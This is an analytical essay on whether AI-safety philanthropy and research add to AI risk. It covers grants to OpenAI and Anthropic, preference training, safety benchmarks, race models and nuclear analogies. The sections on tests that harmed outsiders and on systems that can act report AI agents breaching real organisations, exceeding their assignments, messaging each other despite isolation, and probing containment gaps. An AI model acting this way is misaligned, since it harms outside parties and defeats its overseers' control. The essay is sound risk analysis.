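The $30 million grant to OpenAI probably added little to AI capabilities. OpenAI had been running on other donors' money since 2015, so it would almost certainly have existed without the grant. It would probably have asked those donors for more, or turned to commercial investors somewhat earlier. The main reason for doubt is that AI research is unpredictable, and a laboratory with an extra year's money can afford an expensive experiment that happens to work.

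The benefit is just as uncertain. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but little is public about what Karnofsky achieved on the board. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, he described the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time.

The same post examines OpenAI's later promise, made in 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had at the time to a safety project. The amount of computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06% of the 2027 amount. Nobody has shown that the board seat helped bring about this promise, and even if it did, the promise was worth less than it sounded.

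### Anthropic's early investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in early 2021. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, they did so partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune from Skype and feared that AI could wipe out humanity, led the company's first large funding round.

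That round raised $124 million, and Anthropic (2021) named Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, among the other investors. In the announcement, Dario Amodei said the company wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". A second round, led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, raised $580 million in 2022. Anthropic said it would spend this money on large-scale experiments on the safety of AI models, because some safety problems emerge only at scale. Virologists similarly justified making bird flu more transmissible by saying that they had to create a dangerous virus in order to study it.

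Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy had been "to displace money that doesn't care". He had mixed feelings about Anthropic because he welcomed a company focused on safety but saw adding another competitor as "proliferation", which might speed everyone up.

If Tallinn's investment in Anthropic only displaced money that others would have invested, it added nothing to AI capabilities, and any influence he gained was a benefit. Otherwise, he helped to create a competitor, and the influence has to outweigh the extra danger. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time, so they could probably have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps a little later or on worse terms. That makes the added harm small, but it also means the investment has to be judged by the influence it bought. By 2023 Tallinn was disappointed with that influence. "Plan A failed,"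 he said, after Anthropic and other companies he had funded declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research.

He was kinder about Anthropic itself, which he thought was more safety-conscious than any other AI laboratory he had seen. He said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. A delay like that counts as a reduction in harm, but the benefit doesn't last long if a rival releases a similar product in the meantime, as OpenAI did.

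Unlike a grantmaker, an investor may also get the money back with a profit and spend it on safety work, which raises the possible benefit. But the investor becomes richer if the company grows quickly, which could make them slower to object when growth looks dangerous.

### Researchers who changed sides

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies how fast AI is progressing, received money from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025, three of its researchers announced a company called Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". They noted that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. Fortune reported an angry reaction from people worried about AI, including Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, who called Besiroglu a traitor.

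People were angry partly because they believed Epoch was a safety organisation. Epoch described its work as studying the forces behind AI and forecasting their effects, which is useful both to people who want to slow AI down and to people who want to speed it up. Mechanize's three founders had also openly doubted that AI would lead to catastrophe. The company raised its money from private investors, including the technology executives Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, so no safety funder paid for it directly.

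Safety money may also have contributed less directly, by paying people to become experts, as Atoms for Peace did for Pakistan's Munir Ahmad Khan. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, but can't control how people use what they learned after it ends. Without Epoch, the three founders would still have been able researchers, and they might have joined an AI company sooner. But they might not have met, or learned as much about where AI systems fall short.

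Mechanize's product is also dual use. A simulated office can test whether an AI system can do a job, which a government might want to know before AI starts doing that job. An AI company can use the same simulation to train the system until it succeeds. It is unclear whether Mechanize has advanced AI much, and companies that want such simulations can build them or buy them elsewhere. Its founding is good evidence that people trained with safety money can go on to do capabilities work, but weak evidence that the effect is large.

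### Training models on human preferences

The strongest case against safety research concerns a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training for short. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by learning to predict the next piece of a text. This makes them fluent but not especially helpful, since a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Preference training then adds three steps:

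1. People compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Engineers train another model to score responses so that its scores match those choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces responses with higher scores.

The scoring model usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is

**1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))**

where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, 88%.

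The technique is dual use because the score rewards whatever people like. They may prefer a response because it is honest, declines to help with a crime, or contains a working computer program. The same training can therefore make a model both safer and easier to sell.

Christiano worked on preference training at OpenAI from 2017, hoping it would lead to ways of supervising systems too capable for people to check without help. OpenAI used the technique to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

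Several people in the safety community then argued that preference training had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the technique mattered little to AI companies' income at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it eventually anyway. He also expected safety researchers to account for little of AI's progress, because they are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

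Christiano's main critic in the comments thought he had badly underrated ChatGPT. The critic argued that preference training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation.

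The best test would compare two models that differ only in preference training. OpenAI released a pair that came close. The earlier model was trained on responses that reviewers had rated highly, and the later one had full preference training. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but one commenter found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better. Others pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the later model's data, so the difference between the pair may not be due to preference training alone.

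The critic also cited the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, the nearest substitute for preference training. If so, the substitute produced something that no company could sell, which would seriously weaken Christiano's argument. But that conclusion depends on the guess, and the chatbot may have been hostile simply because Microsoft rushed it.

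The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought this might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and he estimated that the release of ChatGPT did so by one to four weeks overall. The critic thought this money would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten.

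A few weeks could still matter. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing four weeks would then raise it by about 0.08 points. Preference training would be worth the lost time only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than that, for example by making later safety research possible. That is a small reduction to expect from a technique on which so much safety research has been built, but nobody has measured whether preference training achieves it.

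Christiano's claim that companies would have adopted the technique anyway is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the research did more good than harm. Another commenter objected that if preference training was inevitable, so were its benefits. If safety researchers brought it forward by two years, they are responsible for two years of added danger and two years of added safety. Counting only those two years makes both the harm and the benefit smaller than they first appear, and leaves B roughly unchanged. Christiano accepted that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit, and pointed out that most research mainly makes things happen sooner.

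He also argued that holding back useful techniques would let abilities build up unnoticed, making progress faster and more sudden once somebody released the techniques. Prescribed burning follows the same reasoning, but the reasoning fits AI less well because a popular chatbot also attracts money that makes the next system more powerful.

### What safety scores measured in 2024

A funder who can't judge research directly may look for improvement on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety were measuring general ability.

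The researchers combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, choosing the weights that captured the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models they studied, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe on that benchmark.

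| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
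| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The top four benchmarks in the table were therefore at least as closely tied to general ability as the capability tests were. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had this problem. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

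This is a serious warning for anyone who pays by results. A grant for higher TruthfulQA scores could reward the wrong thing, as the HFC-23 credits did, by paying for a more capable model. But the study doesn't show that safety research improved capabilities, or that any funder made this mistake. A high correlation may also mean that more capable models really are safer in some respect, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions. In that case the benchmark is accurate, but safety money aimed at it is probably wasted, because the improvement would have come anyway.

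The correlations also compare different models, whereas a researcher usually tries a technique on one. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models. Researchers can still use it to tell whether a technique has improved a single model's calibration, if that model's accuracy stays the same.

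The models in the study are now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date. A newer result resembles the bottom of the table more than the top. In September 2026, The Next Web reported simulated tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had switched off OpenAI's protective filters. A version of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier and less capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models can't establish a trend, and the count includes only completed attacks, so part of the difference may be that the earlier model tried and failed. Still, better general ability can't be relied on to make a model safer in this respect.

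### Tests that harmed outsiders

To learn how dangerous their AI systems are before release, companies test whether the systems can break into computers. In July 2026 some of these tests did real damage. While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report.

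METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model.

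These were company tests, and no philanthropic grant paid for them, but they are relevant to funders because many safety grants pay for designing or running similar tests. The mechanism is closest to that of the bird-flu experiments. The AI tests compare favourably, though, because the agents already had these abilities and might have caused the same trouble later, when customers used them, whereas the bird-flu teams produced viruses that might never have existed otherwise.

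The incidents also changed what the companies did. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote that month that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. If those pauses led to better containment, the break-ins may have prevented worse ones, though that doesn't justify careless testing. Most of the added harm came from letting the agents reach real computers, so a funder can substantially reduce B by paying for isolation as well as the test.

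### Safety knowledge in a race

Peltzman argued that drivers sped up when their cars became safer, and AI companies might do something similar. The political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors have modelled races in which better safety knowledge leads competitors to build more capable systems.

Suppose that the chance of a disaster is k × c, where c is a system's capability and k is the danger per unit of capability. Safety knowledge cuts k by a share s. Total risk then rises if companies respond by increasing capability by more than

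**s ÷ (1 − s)**

If safety knowledge halves the risk per unit of capability (k), total risk rises only if capability more than doubles. If it cuts k by only 20%, a capability increase of more than 25% is enough to raise total risk.

How much companies respond depends on what was limiting them. In an invented example, two companies compete for a market worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. A company with capability c has a k × c chance of causing a disaster, which would cost it D. If the companies have no other costs, each does best by choosing c = V ÷ (4kD), which makes its chance of causing a disaster V ÷ (4D). With V at $10 billion and D at $50 billion, that chance is 5%, whatever the value of k. If safety knowledge halves k, both companies double their capability and B is exactly 1.

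Chips and staff also cost money, which weakens the response. If each unit of capability initially costs as much in chips and staff as it adds in expected disaster costs, halving k raises capability by only a third. Each company's risk then falls by a third, and B is about 0.33.

In the race, safety knowledge backfires if it also makes the market more valuable, for example because customers will now trust the product. If V doubles when k is halved, each company raises its capability to about 2.7 times the old level, its risk goes up by a third, and B is about 1.7. The most worrying safety research is therefore the kind that also removes a commercial obstacle, as critics say preference training did.

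D includes only the company's own losses, so the company has less reason to hold back when a disaster would mostly hurt other people, just as drivers have less reason to be careful when the risk falls mostly on pedestrians.

GPT-6 Astra comes close to being a clear example of a system that a company released only because it had safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking danger in the company's rules, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Without those refusals, OpenAI would probably not have offered the model to the public. If the safeguards hold, people get the model's other abilities with little added danger, but if somebody finds a way around them, the safeguards will have helped make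 a dangerous system available.

Safety concerns can also delay or stop a release. Tallinn credited Anthropic with holding Claude back, and in September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version of Astra after it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. A company that didn't test its models would not have had that reason to wait.

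Reassurance about safety might also make armed forces more willing to adopt AI. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety groups have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and loosened their meaning. In their view, this makes it easier for armed forces to adopt AI systems that would fail the standards for other dangerous equipment. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, but no government has agreed on a comparable limit for AI.

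Khlaaf and West support this claim by analyzing language and policy, but they don't count the systems that armies adopted because of talk about safety. Fear of falling behind China, which they also blame, might have led armies to buy the same systems without that talk. Their argument is most useful as a warning about grants for safety assessments, since a buyer may treat an assessment as permission even when it sets no standard that the system could fail.

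## Which lessons carry over to AI and where the comparison fails

An AI-safety funder can rarely calculate the offset ratio, B, before making a grant, because nobody knows how much harm the grant will remove or add. But in the earlier cases, people foresaw much of the trouble from how the programs worked. Isidor Rabi warned about Indian plutonium almost 19 years before India's test, and the board in charge of the HFC-23 credits knew early on that factories could profit by making more waste gas.

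### Five questions before a grant

The precedents suggest asking:

1. Does the money build something able to cause the harm? The bird-flu teams had to make a more transmissible virus before they could study it.
2. Does the program count hazard removed, or only activity? The centres for Russian weapons scientists counted people "engaged" in projects, and drifted towards paying people who were never likely to leave for Iran.
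3. Does oversight grow with capacity? The number of BSL-3 laboratories on the CDC's register more than tripled in four years, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28.
4. Who gains if the hazard persists? The HFC-23 factories earned more when they had more gas to burn.
5. Can the funder stop the work? The United States could stop sending India heavy water, but it could not take back a published method for extracting plutonium.

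A bad answer to one of these questions is a reason to look harder at a grant, but not to refuse it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how nuclear trade, especially under Atoms for Peace, sped up construction of plants that could make bomb fuel. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it physically could. Many countries have resisted since. So a "yes" to the first question shows only that harm is possible.

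The second and fourth questions also have to be asked together. The HFC-23 program measured to the tonne how much gas it removed, but it still went wrong because the factories could cheaply make more.

Funders of biology already have a checklist of this kind, NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*. Sam Nunn co-founded NTI, a non-profit, and Marc Lipsitch contributed to the guidance. Funders first judge whether a proposal is scientifically worthwhile, then use a quick screen to let low-risk projects through. The other applicants must show that they will work safely, that they have reduced the remaining risk, that the public will benefit substantially and soon, and that no safer research could achieve the same end. Funders also check whether the institution has set aside money and staff for safety, and whether the researchers have a plan to pause and tell their funders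 if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. The guidance has no procedure yet for research done entirely on computers, so an AI-safety funder can borrow its approach but not its screening test.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, tried a less formal kind of review. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. The panel can't veto grants, and it sees only those that somebody already worries about. It could therefore miss dangers that few people have recognised, just as hardly anybody worried about heavy water in 1955.

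### Two invented grants

Suppose a funder has $5 million and two proposals. A think tank wants the money to study how governments should make AI companies report accidents. A laboratory wants it to train a series of increasingly large language models to find out when they begin to deceive the people testing them.

The think tank builds nothing that could cause an AI disaster. It will be tempted to count reports and meetings, so the funder could instead ask how many accidents companies disclose and fix under the rules the think tank proposes. Funding it requires very little additional oversight. The staff benefit slightly if AI stays frightening, since fear brings in grants, but they have no way to make AI more dangerous. The funder can stop paying after a year, though it can't withdraw an idea that has caught on.

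Ideas can also do damage. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb program, but Germany never came close to building one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including a study in which Katja Grace judged that Szilard's attempts to head off a nuclear catastrophe had limited or ambiguous success at best. A policy paper that convinced a government it was losing an AI race could have a similar effect to the letter's.

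The laboratory's models could cause serious harm only if they were near the strongest in existence, and $5 million is far too little for that. Its methods are a bigger concern, because a better way of training small models may also work on large ones. The number of models trained would be a poor measure of success, and a better one is whether the laboratory produces a test that catches deception in models it has never seen. Each model is larger than the last, so security has to improve as the series goes on. The researchers gain skills that AI companies will pay for, whether or not the project makes anything safer. Once the laboratory publishes a model, nobody can delete every copy.

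The funder can improve most of these answers by releasing the money one model at a time, paying for isolated computers, and agreeing beforehand which results stay private. It should also ask the laboratory NTI's question about whether there are safer alternatives, since models that companies have already trained might serve just as well. If so, using them would avoid most of the added harm while keeping most of the benefit.

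### No counterpart to weapons-grade uranium

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear power has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, and that AI has none, because the same system that helps chemists design medicines could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear work was less clear than comparisons with AI suggest. India had a civilian explanation for extracting plutonium, and suppliers set a limit of 20% uranium enrichment, dropped it and later restored it. Still, they had a usable threshold, and nobody has found one for AI that works as well.

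Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that the most advanced chips depend on one manufacturer in Taiwan and one maker of machine tools in the Netherlands. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips into China, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Hatz reviews work pointing out that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation that detectors could find. Hatz also reviews a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could make the problem as manageable as those they have handled under nuclear treaties, if they focus on chips and develop the methods early. Even then, counting chips would show how much computing someone can do but not what it is for, because a laboratory studying deception would use the same chips as a company building a product.

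The larger difference is that a trained model is easier to copy than a reactor. Reactors take years to build, and intelligence agencies notice when one crosses a border, whereas a model is a file. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training. Nuclear aid added one government at a time to N in the formula, but a released model can add everyone who has the hardware to run it.

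Encryption, one of four technologies RAND compared with AI, is a closer match on this point. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, but copies spread over the internet, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

Another difference, which AI Frontiers raises, is that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while an AI system becomes more useful by degrees. Harm from an AI grant may therefore build up in small amounts, without an event like India's nuclear test of May 18, 1974 to show the funder that something went wrong.

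### Atoms for Peace as a model for AI

Some writers want to repeat Eisenhower's bargain anyway. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and keeping advanced chips and computing away from states that stay outside the agreement. The Harvard JOLT Digest welcomed the plan as an answer to the lack of clear leadership on catastrophic AI risks.

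O'Keefe recognises that a country could accept chips or trained models, then leave the agreement and keep them, which is the danger Atoms for Peace ran into. One of the possible benefits he lists, subsidised use of models that run on somebody else's computers, is a partial remedy. A supplier can't take back a model it has handed over, but it can quickly cut off this kind of access, much as the United States could threaten to cut off the fuel for Taiwan's power stations.

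However, recipients worry that access can be withdrawn, even though this reassures the supplier. Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides access to a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. *Access is Not Safety* (Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that the project first opened to European organisations in June 2026 and that Europe then lost its access. A government that has seen this happen will give up less in return for a promise of access.

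China might also reject the plan because it sees it as a way to make American dominance permanent. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the American proposal for international control of atomic energy in 1946 for the same reason. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join.

*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series by Hatz and a co-author, is more skeptical of the bargain itself. It credits Atoms for Peace with helping to create the IAEA and the norms around nuclear trade, but blames it for speeding up the spread of weapons in some cases. The series finds three obstacles to a similar bargain for AI. First, there is no "weapons-grade" AI to give up, and nobody can reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. Second, competition makes it hard for the leaders to convincingly promise to put safety first. Third, restricting chips could deepen the split between rival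 blocs and set off the race it was meant to prevent.

Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments" instead. Developers carry on until a test finds a dangerous capability agreed on in advance, which triggers the safeguards. A Carnegie Endowment primer (2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. They improve on counting chips because they target the hazard itself. But they rely on tests finding the capability before somebody uses it, and on somebody being willing to act. Congress, for example, let the president waive the conditions for Cooperative Threat Reduction when Russia first failed to meet them.

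Hatz's review argues that a precedent can be a useful warning even when the technologies differ. This is truer for some of the five questions than for others. Paying for activity, or paying people who profit from the hazard, goes wrong for reasons that don't depend on the technology, so those lessons should carry over almost intact. Whether a funder can stop the work depends on what the work produces, and in this respect software is more like a published virus recipe than a reactor.

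Law and Ho examine the IAEA's dual mission of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. Some AI funders are in a similar position. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI-safety research in 2025, but Manifund describes Schmidt Sciences' wider AI funding as aimed more at beneficial uses and at speeding up AI capabilities.

### $725 billion and $1.85 billion

The National Institutes of Health was the main funder of American infection research, and the US government decided which American reactors went abroad. When either refused, much of the work stopped. AI-safety funders have nothing like that power. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

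Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 390 times the combined 2026 estimates for the 13 AI-safety funders in Manifund's main table, which total about $1.85 billion, even though the funders' total is more than three times the 2025 figure of about $566 million.

Both figures are rough. More than half of the safety total is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and that money also covers other catastrophic risks. The total includes some grants twice, because one funder gave to another. It leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Also, not all of the $725 billion goes to AI.

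If AI progress were proportional to spending, this ratio would almost settle the matter. Moving the whole $1.85 billion into capabilities work would add 0.26% to the four companies' spending, so a year's progress would arrive about 22 hours early.

But a discovery can have an effect far larger than the grant that paid for it. Suppose a $5 million project finds a technique that lets everyone get 1% more out of their computing equipment. Applied to $725 billion of equipment, that is worth about $7 billion. If another team would have found it six months later, the grant is responsible for perhaps half of that in the first year, which is still about 700 times what it cost. Training on human preferences is the most likely real example, and both its critics and its defenders put its effect in weeks, not hours.

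A grant to start an organisation can be multiplied in the same way, because others then add their own money. Halcyon Futures, a funder that helps start AI-safety and security organisations, reports 30 launches and $500 million of later funding from others. If one of those organisations turned to capabilities work, the size of the first grant would be a poor measure of the funder's part in it. Grants to individuals work similarly on a smaller scale. By November 2026 the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, who would take what they learned with them if they later joined an AI company.

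(All of this works for safety too. A cheap technique that makes every company's models safer spreads just as easily, so the multiplication is a reason to care which technique a grant is likely to find, not a reason to avoid research.)

If companies would soon have done the capabilities part of a project anyway, but nobody would have done the safety part, a grant for the project is responsible for most of the benefit and little of the harm. B is therefore lower than for a government paying for a virus nobody else was going to make. This argument is weaker for new ideas than for work that companies are already racing to do.

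More safety funding now depends on AI companies doing well, which affects who gains if the hazard persists. The OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million for 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it donates those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to avoid having a financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. This removes the funder's motive to protect the shares, though the malaria charity still gains if the companies grow. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

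Chuzeville (2026) warns in *AI safety philanthropic capital* that the field may be heading for a "funding shock". The warning rests on one person's scenario model, which starts from an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending on all causes. AI safety would get some fraction of that, and even a few per cent would rival this year's total for the field. After 2001, biodefense money arrived faster than anybody could work out how many laboratories the country needed.

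### Systems that can act

With AI, the dangerous ability and the useful product are often the same thing, whereas a company can sell electricity without selling plutonium, or a vaccine without selling the germ. For example, a system that can find security flaws is useful both to the people who repair them and to thieves. Customers therefore pay companies to make the hazard more capable, unlike in the case of bird flu.

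An AI system can also act, and it can attack somebody without being a weapon. AI Frontiers concluded in June 2025 that AI is "not a weapon at all", and most of its uses are civilian, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Most laboratory safety assumes that whatever is contained won't search for a way out, but an AI agent might. Suppose a sealed computer system has 20 possible gaps, each with an independent 1% chance of being open by mistake. Something that drifts against one gap at random gets out 1% of the time. An agent that tries all 20 gets out if any of them is open, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Ron Fouchier multiplied together the chances that each of his precautions would fail. For an agent, the result of that calculation gets worse as the system becomes more capable, so the isolation has to improve with every new model even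 if the number of tests stays the same.

In one way, AI tests are easier to supervise than experiments with germs. Computers keep records, so within about six weeks of the break-in METR could reconstruct what the agents had written to each other, whereas the *Brucella* infection in Texas took a year to come out.

### Why famous cases can't give a base rate

India's bomb is famous because nuclear aid went wrong there, but few people have heard of the dozens of countries that received a research reactor and used it to make medical isotopes.

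Histories can make backfiring look much more common than it is, because historians may write more often about programs that backfire. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 risk-reduction programs backfire, and historians write about 16 of those but only about 10 of the other 980. A reader of the histories would see a backfire rate of 62% (16 of 26), when the true rate is 2%.

The bias can also run the other way, since some harm is never discovered and some, like the extra construction behind a levee, takes decades to appear. Several writers in Hatz's review acknowledge related problems. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe note that their history of early nuclear diplomacy has a sample of one and relies on a possibly biased record, and Toby Ord points out that history never shows what would have happened otherwise.

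The studies that began with a complete list, such as every American state's seat-belt law or a national database of levees, are better evidence, and they mostly found offsets well below 1. But seat belts have little in common with grants to AI laboratories, so these studies can't supply the missing rate either.

AI-safety funders could start collecting their own data. Manifund's Trace database lists more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders since 2007. A researcher could draw 300 at random and compare each one's results with what would probably have happened without it. If none had backfired, the rule of thumb used earlier for laboratory accidents would put the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. Even at that rate, the total harm could be large, because 1% of the database is about 49 grants, and one of those could be the grant that founded a leading AI company. The researcher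 would therefore also need to examine all the largest and most unusual grants.

### The cost of turning a grant down

A funder who refuses every doubtful grant avoids adding to the danger but does nothing to reduce it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that companies have too little reason to prevent misuse of their systems because the public would bear most of the damage. It estimated that technical research on misuse and related problems accounted for about 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year in spending. That estimate is older and covers less than the $1.85 billion figure.

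IFP also argues that the order of discoveries matters. If defenders are the first to get a tool for finding security flaws, they can repair their software before attackers search it. A funder who declines to pay for the tool because it is dual use may only ensure that attackers get one first. IFP concedes that parts of biology favour the attacker and that some knowledge there needs restricting. The essay introduces a list of projects that IFP wants people to build, so IFP has a reason to stress the harm of hesitating.

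Waiting for better information is also risky. Ord studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies got key ideas out despite its security. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be so close behind that there would be hardly any time for it.

These arguments are sound but easy to abuse. American officials defended Atoms for Peace by saying nuclear knowledge would spread anyway, and virologists said nature might already be making the virus. People can defend almost any dangerous project by claiming that the alternative is worse. The useful comparison is with the best other use of the same money, which NTI advises funders to consider.

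Suppose that, of the two invented grants, the model-training project would remove 100 units of expected harm with a B of 0.4, for a net gain of 60. The policy project would remove 50 units with a B of 0.02, for a net gain of 49. A funder who refuses both gives up 60 units of net gain, while one who chooses the policy project gives up 11. If the training project's B is above 0.51, the policy project becomes the better choice.

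A small chance of a very bad result is enough to push it there. If the funder thinks B is probably 0.2 but has a one-in-four chance of being 3, the average is 0.9 and the training project's expected gain falls to 10. The policy project is then much better, but the training project would still be slightly better than nothing if the think tank had not applied.
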